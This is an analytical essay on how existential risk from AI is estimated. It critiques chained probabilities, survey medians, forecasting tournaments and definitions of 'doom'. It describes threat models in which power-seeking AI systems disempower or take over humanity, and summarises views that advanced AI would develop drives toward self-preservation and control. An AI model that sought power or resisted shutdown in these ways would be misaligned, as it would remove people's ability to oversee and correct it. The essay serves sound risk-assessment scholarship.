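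The multiplication is only valid if the failures are independent, or if each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. Suppose that an accidental nuclear war requires a false alarm and an officer who believes it. In nine years out of ten, the chance of a false alarm is 10% and the chance that an officer believes it is 1%. In the tenth year there is an international crisis, and the chances are 50% and 20%. Averaged over the ten years, the chance of a false alarm is 14% and the chance that an officer would believe one is 2.9%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.4% a year. But the true figure is 1.1%, because officers are most likely to believe false alarms in the years when false alarms are most common.

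A Bayesian network can include the crisis as a common cause, but it needs far more inputs. If an event has five possible causes, each either present or absent, the modeller must supply its probability under each of the 32 combinations. Engineers may be able to get these from records for a well-studied chemical plant, but someone modelling existential risk would have to guess most of them. Beard and colleagues warn that the modeller's priors can strongly affect the results when evidence is sparse. In 2020 they knew of no one who had applied such a network directly to existential risk.

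### Individual and pooled judgement

Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI.

An individual judgement can draw on a great deal of evidence, but nobody else can see how the person got from the evidence to the number. Beard and colleagues describe several remedies, such as estimating each danger separately or stating how far each piece of evidence moves the estimate. They also cite research suggesting that most people can learn to judge their own uncertainty reliably with a few hours' training. Few people who published estimates reported having had such training, and many gave a precise figure and then hedged it with vague language.

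Surveys pool many judgements, usually by taking the median. If people's errors are independent, they tend to cancel out. If everyone has read the same book, they don't, and asking more people won't help. Medians also behave oddly when combined. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| | Superintelligent AI is built | It causes extinction, if built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
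| Expert B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Expert C | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The median expert gives an 18% chance of extinction. But multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 50% × 20%, or 10%. The same views can therefore produce two quite different survey figures, depending on whether experts estimate the outcome directly or in stages.

Structured methods are meant to improve the answers before they are pooled. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, a panel answers a question, a facilitator circulates the anonymous answers and the reasons for them, and the panel answers again. A good interviewer can also improve the answers. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and then what such a disease would have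 to be like. By the end, only one specialist still called it impossible, and that specialist was assuming that public health services would stop it.

Beard and colleagues think existential risk researchers should use such methods more. But discussion can push a group towards an extreme, or lead people to agree for the sake of agreement. Discussion helps a panel make better use of what its members know, whereas the dispute about AI is over how much there is to know.

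### The reference-class problem

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Counting requires a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the frequency. A car insurer can use drivers of the same age in the same city. People have suggested several classes for extinction by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

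There is no theory of AI comparable to the physics of asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from thousands of observed small ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions about physics to help estimate how big an impact must be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than those used for asteroids, and point out that they don't address loss of control. The remaining basis for estimates is judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

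The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every serious account of probability faces a reference-class problem. Suppose we want the chance that Ben, a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons, will live to 80. Men of 60 have one survival rate, smokers another and marathon runners a third, and there may be too few marathon-running smokers to measure their rate. Calling the probability a credence doesn't remove the problem, because Ben's doctor still has to decide which facts about him matter. A theory that lets the doctor hold any consistent credence avoids the problem only by giving no guidance about which one to hold.

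Life insurance also lacks an obviously correct reference class, so that can't disqualify estimates of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They say that there is never a clearly correct class, and that AI differs from other cases in degree, because the estimate changes much more with the choice of class. They suggest that estimates for car accidents might vary by 20%, but for AI the range is enormous. We could compare AI to earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity in thousands of recorded cases, or to the arrival of a more capable species, where the record is worse, since several other kinds of human died out after ours spread (though researchers dispute why).

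This is a good reason for a government to give such estimates little weight, but it applies to optimistic estimates too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk. That is also a probability judgement about an unprecedented event, with no better reference class than the estimates they reject. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a respectable political principle but does not show that the risk is low.

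### Carlsmith's chain

A forecaster without a reference class can break the judgement into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
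| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but look attractive enough to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

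Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. The method's main advantage is that critics can see which estimate they disagree with. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can lower the third figure and recalculate.

However, the result is less stable than the individual steps. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps, according to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay. He would not have needed to change them much, because raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 80% becomes 92%, doubles the product. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show whether 40% or 46% was right.

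Multiplying a long chain of probabilities may also produce an answer that is too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, though that alone does not refute the estimate, because things with a 2% chance do happen. But a candidate who has survived four stages has probably shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. People fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened, and they are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%.

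Carlsmith's chain is open to this objection, though he wrote the condition into every step. It also leaves out disasters caused by obedient systems with a malicious owner, as Ord's figure for "unaligned" AI may do. If Carlsmith's figures for the steps are right, the total probability of an AI catastrophe must therefore be higher than their product.

### Averaging over uncertain steps

Carlsmith's figures are best guesses, and the true values might be far from them. To see why this matters, suppose a catastrophe requires only three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. If the steps are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations of these probabilities.

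| Steps with probability 0.9 | Share of cases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1/8 | 72.9% |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 12.5%. But the chance is 0.9% or less in half the cases, because a single low step makes the product small and a high step elsewhere can't offset it. The geometric mean, which is the eighth root of the eight results multiplied together, is only 2.7%.

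*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies this reasoning to Carlsmith's chain. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted to test its own estimates of AI risk. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, using a version of the steps that assumed advanced AI would be invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied them. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, and this became the headline figure. (Strictly, the essay averages odds rather than probabilities. That would turn the 2.7% in the three-step example into 3.2%.)

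Critics of the essay replied that decisions should be based on the arithmetic mean. The three-step example shows that they were right. If there were 8,000 planets, with 1,000 for each of the eight combinations, about 1,000 planets in total (12.5%) would suffer a catastrophe. An insurer who charged for a 2.7% risk would collect only enough to cover 216 planets and would go bankrupt. The arithmetic mean of the essay's 5,000 results is about 9.7%, roughly six times its headline figure.

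The same choice of average also inflated the 18.7% figure. For each step, the essay took the geometric mean of the odds, which moves the average of a set of mostly high answers closer to 100%. With ordinary averages, the product of the steps is about 9.7%. Most of the fall from 18.7% to the headline figure of 1.6% therefore comes from the averaging method, which raised the first figure and lowered the second.

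The geometric mean of odds is suited to combining rival opinions, and some forecasters recommend it as the default way to do so. If three experts give odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 to 100. But each of the essay's 5,000 results could combine answers from as many as six people, so the results were not anybody's opinions.

Mixing people's answers in this way also assumes that the steps are unrelated. Suppose instead that the steps in the three-step example move together, so that all three are 0.1 or all three are 0.9. The mean is then (0.1% + 72.9%) ÷ 2, or 36.5%, nearly three times as high as before, while the geometric mean is still 2.7%. Carlsmith's steps could well be related, since a system that is hard to make safe may also be hard to contain. The essay acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are related. The method was also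 sensitive to a few extreme answers, and removing some of them raised the central figure to about 7%.

The essay uses the approach of a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. They pointed out that the average number of civilisations can be large even if there are probably none. If a coin toss decides between ten billion civilisations and zero, the average is five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising. This point does not apply to the risk from AI, because the quantity being averaged is already a probability. A coin toss between a 3% and a 33% chance of catastrophe gives an 18% chance overall.

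The essay's claim that we probably live in a "low-risk world" is also unclear. One respondent's 50% might be like the credence for the urn known to hold 50 red balls, and another's like the credence for the urn with the unknown mixture. The survey recorded the same number for both, so it shows how much people disagree, not how likely each kind of world is.

Even so, the essay is right that the mean hides useful information. On the 8,000 planets, 729 of the 1,000 catastrophes happen in the group where all three steps have high probabilities. A test that could identify that group would let people concentrate their efforts there and leave most of the other planets alone. The essay therefore recommends more research into which kind of world we live in, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the 1.6%.

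### The optimizer's curse

Errors also matter more when someone ranks several dangers. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described what they called the optimizer's curse. If a person estimates the value of several options and picks the one that looks best, the estimate for that option will tend to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to come first if the error favours it.

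The same thing happens when analysts rank dangers. Suppose that ten poorly understood dangers each have a true probability of 1%, and that an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be zero, 1% or 2%. The chance that at least one estimate is 2% is 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98%, so the danger at the top of the list will almost always look twice as likely as it is. If the list also includes an eleventh danger with a probability of 1.5%, which the analyst can measure exactly, it will be the most likely of them all but will rank below at least one of the others 98% of the time. Ranking therefore tends to put the least understood dangers at the top.

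Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a prior for how large such values usually are and moving each estimate towards it, with the least reliable estimates moving furthest. An analyst who knew that all ten of the poorly understood dangers had a probability of 1% would ignore the 2% estimate altogether. But nobody knows how large existential risks usually are, so nobody can say how large the correction should be.

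Ord's table puts the risk from AI at three times the next largest risk, yet AI is also among the dangers with the least evidence behind them. The curse could produce that pattern, but the pattern could also arise because AI really is the greatest danger. Ord could answer that his figures are credences based on all the evidence, so they should already be adjusted for their unreliability. That is the right standard, but a reader can't check whether he adjusted them enough.

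People who give only a p(doom) for AI have not ranked anything, so the curse does not affect them directly. But interviewers ask them about AI rather than supervolcanoes partly because earlier writers ranked AI first. If those writers overestimated the danger because of a mistaken assumption, anyone who shares the assumption will repeat the error.

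## What expert surveys and forecasting tournaments found

Pooling many people's judgements might produce better estimates than asking one person, especially if the people have to defend their answers to someone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research organisation, tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological dangers, climate change or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these two figures the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI.)

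### How the tournament worked

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first gave their estimates privately. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. Next, FRI merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million words.

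The Forecasting Research Institute spent about six months on definitions. A "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The participants were therefore all estimating the same events by the same dates, unlike most people who give a p(doom).

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy was harder. For short-range questions, FRI set money aside to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which lets people expect to earn most by stating what they really believe. This fails for extinction, as an ordinary bet does, because nobody would be left to collect. Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that survival would also be weak evidence of who forecast better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 3% chance and another gives it 0.4%. They have then given survival 97% and 99.6%, a ratio of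 1.03, so survival should barely change anyone's view of which forecaster was better.

FRI's substitute was reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more if they came close. In an earlier experiment, FRI researchers had divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. They offered the first group no reward for accuracy, the second a reward for matching the truth, and the third a reward for matching a panel of superforecasters. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

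But those were short-range questions, which superforecasters are known to answer well. If superforecasters are all wrong about extinction, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting those wrong forecasts. The published medians are mostly the participants' own estimates, for which they received no direct reward, so Hadshar's description of the long-range forecasts as "incentivized" needs some qualification.

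The participants were not a random sample of experts or superforecasters. About 500 people applied, and FRI's assistants decided who counted as an expert. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. Selection probably affected the superforecasters too. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the risk.

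### The estimates

These are the median answers for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural, non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

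(The experts' figures for all causes, and for natural causes, pool experts on every subject.)

The two groups agreed about dangers with a record of past events, such as asteroids and volcanoes, but disagreed about dangers with no comparable record. This makes it unlikely that the experts simply give higher numbers for everything.

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a larger factor for earlier dates. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, 37 times by 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 200 times by 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%). This is partly because the experts expected advanced AI in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060.

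Different expectations about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive can't explain the whole gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters'.

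Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates. Among the superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, known as reciprocal scoring, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, though that group had only five people. If reciprocal scoring identifies good long-range forecasters, the low estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of existential risk, so scores on the short-range questions don't help in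 choosing between the groups.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the groups together. For extinction by AI, the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, while the ratio between the medians fell from 12 to about eight. Karger puts little weight on this convergence, because participants who have been talking to each other are not independent, which makes the usual test of statistical significance unreliable. The medians could also have moved partly because participants dropped out. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters.

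In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude more bluntly that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were.

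That evidence fits their explanation, but it fits others too. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without being biased. Participants can also misjudge each other's opinions without being wrong about AI.

Several participants blamed the format. In an account that Alexander quotes, Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies to comments and forgetting the subject in the meantime.

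FRI later brought together 22 people, in one group worried about AI and one sceptical group, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger judged that they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged, which suggests that thin debate was not the main problem. The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the disagreement. The best one they found could be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

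The worried group and the sceptics did agree on some surprising things. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to an outcome from a list that included extinction and the loss of half the population. At a constant rate, that 30% is about 3.5% per century, far above the 0.1% the sceptics gave for this century. This is partly because the list covers more than extinction, but the sceptics also seem to think most of the danger comes after 2100.

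A forecaster's general outlook probably affects their estimates as well. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological dangers too. They may be pessimists, or they may have noticed that one fragile political system has to deal with all three. Karger doesn't think the data can show which explanation is right.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

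FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

FRI then asked the same people for odds in the form "1 in X", after showing them the probabilities of eight or ten other events, some of them very rare. Although the respondents had learned nothing about AI in between, their median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than before. Their median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

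One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known experiment, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

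Asking for a percentage may have a similar effect even if the question doesn't mention a number, because most people are used to percentages between 1 and 99. Someone who means "hardly any chance" will naturally say 1% or 2%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told interviewers that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

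The test changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Commenters on FRI's announcement disagreed about which mattered more and suggested testing them separately, for instance by giving common events in odds and rare ones in percentages. When FRI removed the rarest examples from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number left. They apparently meant "as unlikely as possible" rather than any particular probability, so their answers depended on which numbers the list included.

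The public's second answer for extinction from all causes together, 1 in 15 million, is hard to defend because it is 600 times lower than the figure of about 1 in 25,000 that the tournament's experts and superforecasters agreed on for natural causes alone. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 1 in 30 million as the public's real estimate and dismiss 2% as an illusion.

Examples can make people's estimates more accurate when there is a known answer to check against. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she revised her guess to one in 70,000, closer to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. For extinction, nobody knows which examples would make people's estimates more accurate.

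The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not tried the test on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview in September 2024. An FRI employee, who stressed that the opinion was personal, commented below the institute's announcement that the effect was probably smaller for these groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but as another commenter replied, the employee could be right and the effect on the estimates could still be huge, for example if a change of format lowered the experts' figures by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by 1,000.

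There is some evidence that superforecasters have trouble with questions of this kind. In the tournament, their median estimate was a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In a later FRI study, another group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The second death toll is one-eightieth of the first, so it should be far more likely to be exceeded, yet it received the lower estimate. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because they came from different people and the second period ended five years earlier. Still, both groups seem to have responded to the idea of a nuclear catastrophe and paid little attention to the death toll.

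### The AI Impacts surveys

The tournament had only about 30 AI experts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed far more people, but with far less discussion among them. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Three random groups each received a different version of the question about extinction.

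| Probability that... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| the same happens within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 10% | 19% |

The third event is a special case of the first, because people who go extinct through failing to control an AI system have gone extinct because of AI advances. So the third median should be no higher than the first, but it was twice as high. Chance could produce a difference between random groups, but AI Impacts had found the same two medians in 2022. A more likely explanation is that mentioning a cause helps people picture how an event would happen, which makes it seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman also documented this error and called it the conjunction fallacy.

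In another question, researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst effect was again 5%. This format makes very small answers awkward. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter 0.0001% and make the other four add up to 99.9999%, and may well settle for zero or 1%.

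These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 3%, because "disempowerment" includes futures in which everybody survives. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so the half of respondents who gave a probability of 5% or more were only about 7.5% of those invited. The researchers who didn't respond may have been less worried than those who did, or just busier, and a larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't settle which.

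### Why experts disagree

AI Impacts measured what researchers believe but did little to find out why. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research, but did not ask for their p(doom).

The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

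Many respondents didn't know the arguments for the second view. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

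Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation). Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had the respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology in general, and found no clear change in their opinions. One passage is a weak test, but the result matches what FRI found after 50 to 100 hours of argument.

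The sample is also a problem, because only about 10% of the people emailed for the survey replied, and most of the few safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme that supported it.

His most useful result may be that the two clusters overlap. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a person can think that the chance is 1%, that other people exaggerate it, and that 1% is enough to worry about.

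### What a median can mean

The median is a fair summary when answers are close together, but the tournament's answers were very far apart. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction by AI, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave estimates below 0.00002%. Most of the AI experts' estimates were spread between 0.1% and near certainty.

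Suppose five people estimate a risk at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%. The median is 0.4%, the arithmetic mean is 7.1% and the geometric mean is 0.14%. If the highest estimate rises from 30% to 90%, the arithmetic mean rises to 19% and the median doesn't change. If the lowest estimate falls to one in a trillion, the geometric mean falls to 0.009% and the median again doesn't change. The median's resistance to extreme answers is useful if those answers are careless, but a drawback if one of them is right.

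A panel's median can depend heavily on who takes part. If 11 sceptics estimate 0.1% and ten worried people estimate 25%, the median is 0.1%. If two more worried people join, the median becomes 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. Real groups are less neatly divided, but FRI's two camps and Field's two clusters suggest that how a panel is recruited can affect its median a good deal. The tournament's combined median would have been higher with more experts and fewer superforecasters.

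For extinction from all causes, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median was only about twice the bottom. That interval indicates how much the median might have varied if FRI had recruited other superforecasters in the same way. It can be narrow even when the individual answers differ by many orders of magnitude or are all wrong.

A median of 0.38% means that about half of a particular group gave a lower number and half gave a higher one when asked in a particular way. Using it as the probability of extinction means trusting the middle member of that group. The ministry that should buy protection only if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5% would buy it if it used the five people's arithmetic mean, but not if it used their median. It should use the mean if it thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right, for the same reason as the insurer of the 8,000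 planets, but not if it suspects that the person who said 30% hasn't thought about the question.

Some decisions are the same whether they rely on the experts' or the superforecasters' estimates. Karger advises running the calculation with both to see whether the answer changes. FRI asked the participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the chance of extinction by AI differed by a factor of eight.

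## Value choices inside an estimate

Unlike the participants in the tournament, people who give a p(doom) in an interview usually have to decide for themselves which outcomes are bad enough to count and what to assume about efforts to prevent them. Anyone who acts on the number must decide how much the outcome matters and who has to prove their case before a government steps in. Evidence alone can't settle these choices, because they depend partly on what a person values.

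Some of the choices are merely unstated, and the estimator could explain them in a sentence if asked. Others would stay hidden from the reader even after the estimator answered.

### Which outcomes count

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models, published an unusually detailed list of probabilities for his views on AI risk. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the list. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future in the same period.

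These events overlap, but his list gives enough detail to separate them.

| What happens | Probability | AI takeover? | Most humans die? | Future irreversibly damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
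| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
| **Total of the "yes" rows** | | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

(The second row may include some takeovers that kill most people more than ten years later.)

Christiano could therefore truthfully answer "what is your p(doom)?" with 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. The 15% is his 22% without the seven points for takeovers by AI systems that other AI systems built. None of these figures is his probability of extinction, since by "most humans" he means more than half.

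Fortune (2023) quoted him as giving up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die. These figures roughly match the 46% and the 11% in his list, and they seem contradictory only if read as answers to the same question. Grey and Segerie list him at 46% in a table of well-known estimates, well above the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 20%. His 11% would have put him below Bengio and close to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, at 10%. Grey and Segerie do warn that the people in their table define "doom" differently.

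Christiano says he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Those answers differ by up to a factor of two, whereas changing the definition shifts his answer by a factor of four.

Other people's answers change in the same way. In the forum thread *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, puts his p(doom) in single digits if "doom" means that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone. His figure is higher for human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. Academic papers also define p(doom) differently. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say the term typically refers to human extinction this century, while Grey and Segerie also include permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation.

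Some of these outcomes are easier to define than others. We could check whether most humans had died in a war by counting the survivors. But Christiano's 15% for other kinds of ruin includes "making unwise commitments", and people with different values will disagree about which commitments are unwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines disempowerment as a permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and notes that it could happen while people stayed alive and prosperous. People would also disagree about whether that was a disaster or an acceptable way to live.

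A comment below the forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* shows how this can mislead people. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90%, and Bob says that his is 5%. Both think humanity will very probably lose control to machines, and neither is particularly worried that the machines will kill everyone. Bob leaves the loss of control out of his figure because he thinks the benefits of AI justify it, but Alice concludes that he thinks it unlikely. They actually disagree about whether that future would be bad. This is ambiguity in Stirling's sense, a dispute over which outcomes count, so better evidence about AI would not resolve it. The disagreement is merely unstated, and Alice could discover it by asking Bob what his 5% covers.

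### Lost potential

That question works less well when the definition refers to lost value. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the best-known definitions of existential risk build in the ethics of one small group. They call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be good for humans to become, or give way to, beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they see great value in creating additional happy people. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, we ought to do whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future.

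Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would include a future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, putting it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

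Bostrom could rightly answer that two outcomes in the same category needn't be equally bad. But a single probability of existential catastrophe adds their probabilities together, so a reader can't tell how much of the total comes from each.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share these values. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be fewer still. They accept that an unpopular theory may be right, but they argue that researchers who speak for humanity take a risk if they rely on one theory that most people do not hold.

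Ord's definition seems to avoid this because it leaves open what humanity's "potential" is. He proposes that we first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know whether we are safe until we know what would count as losing our potential.

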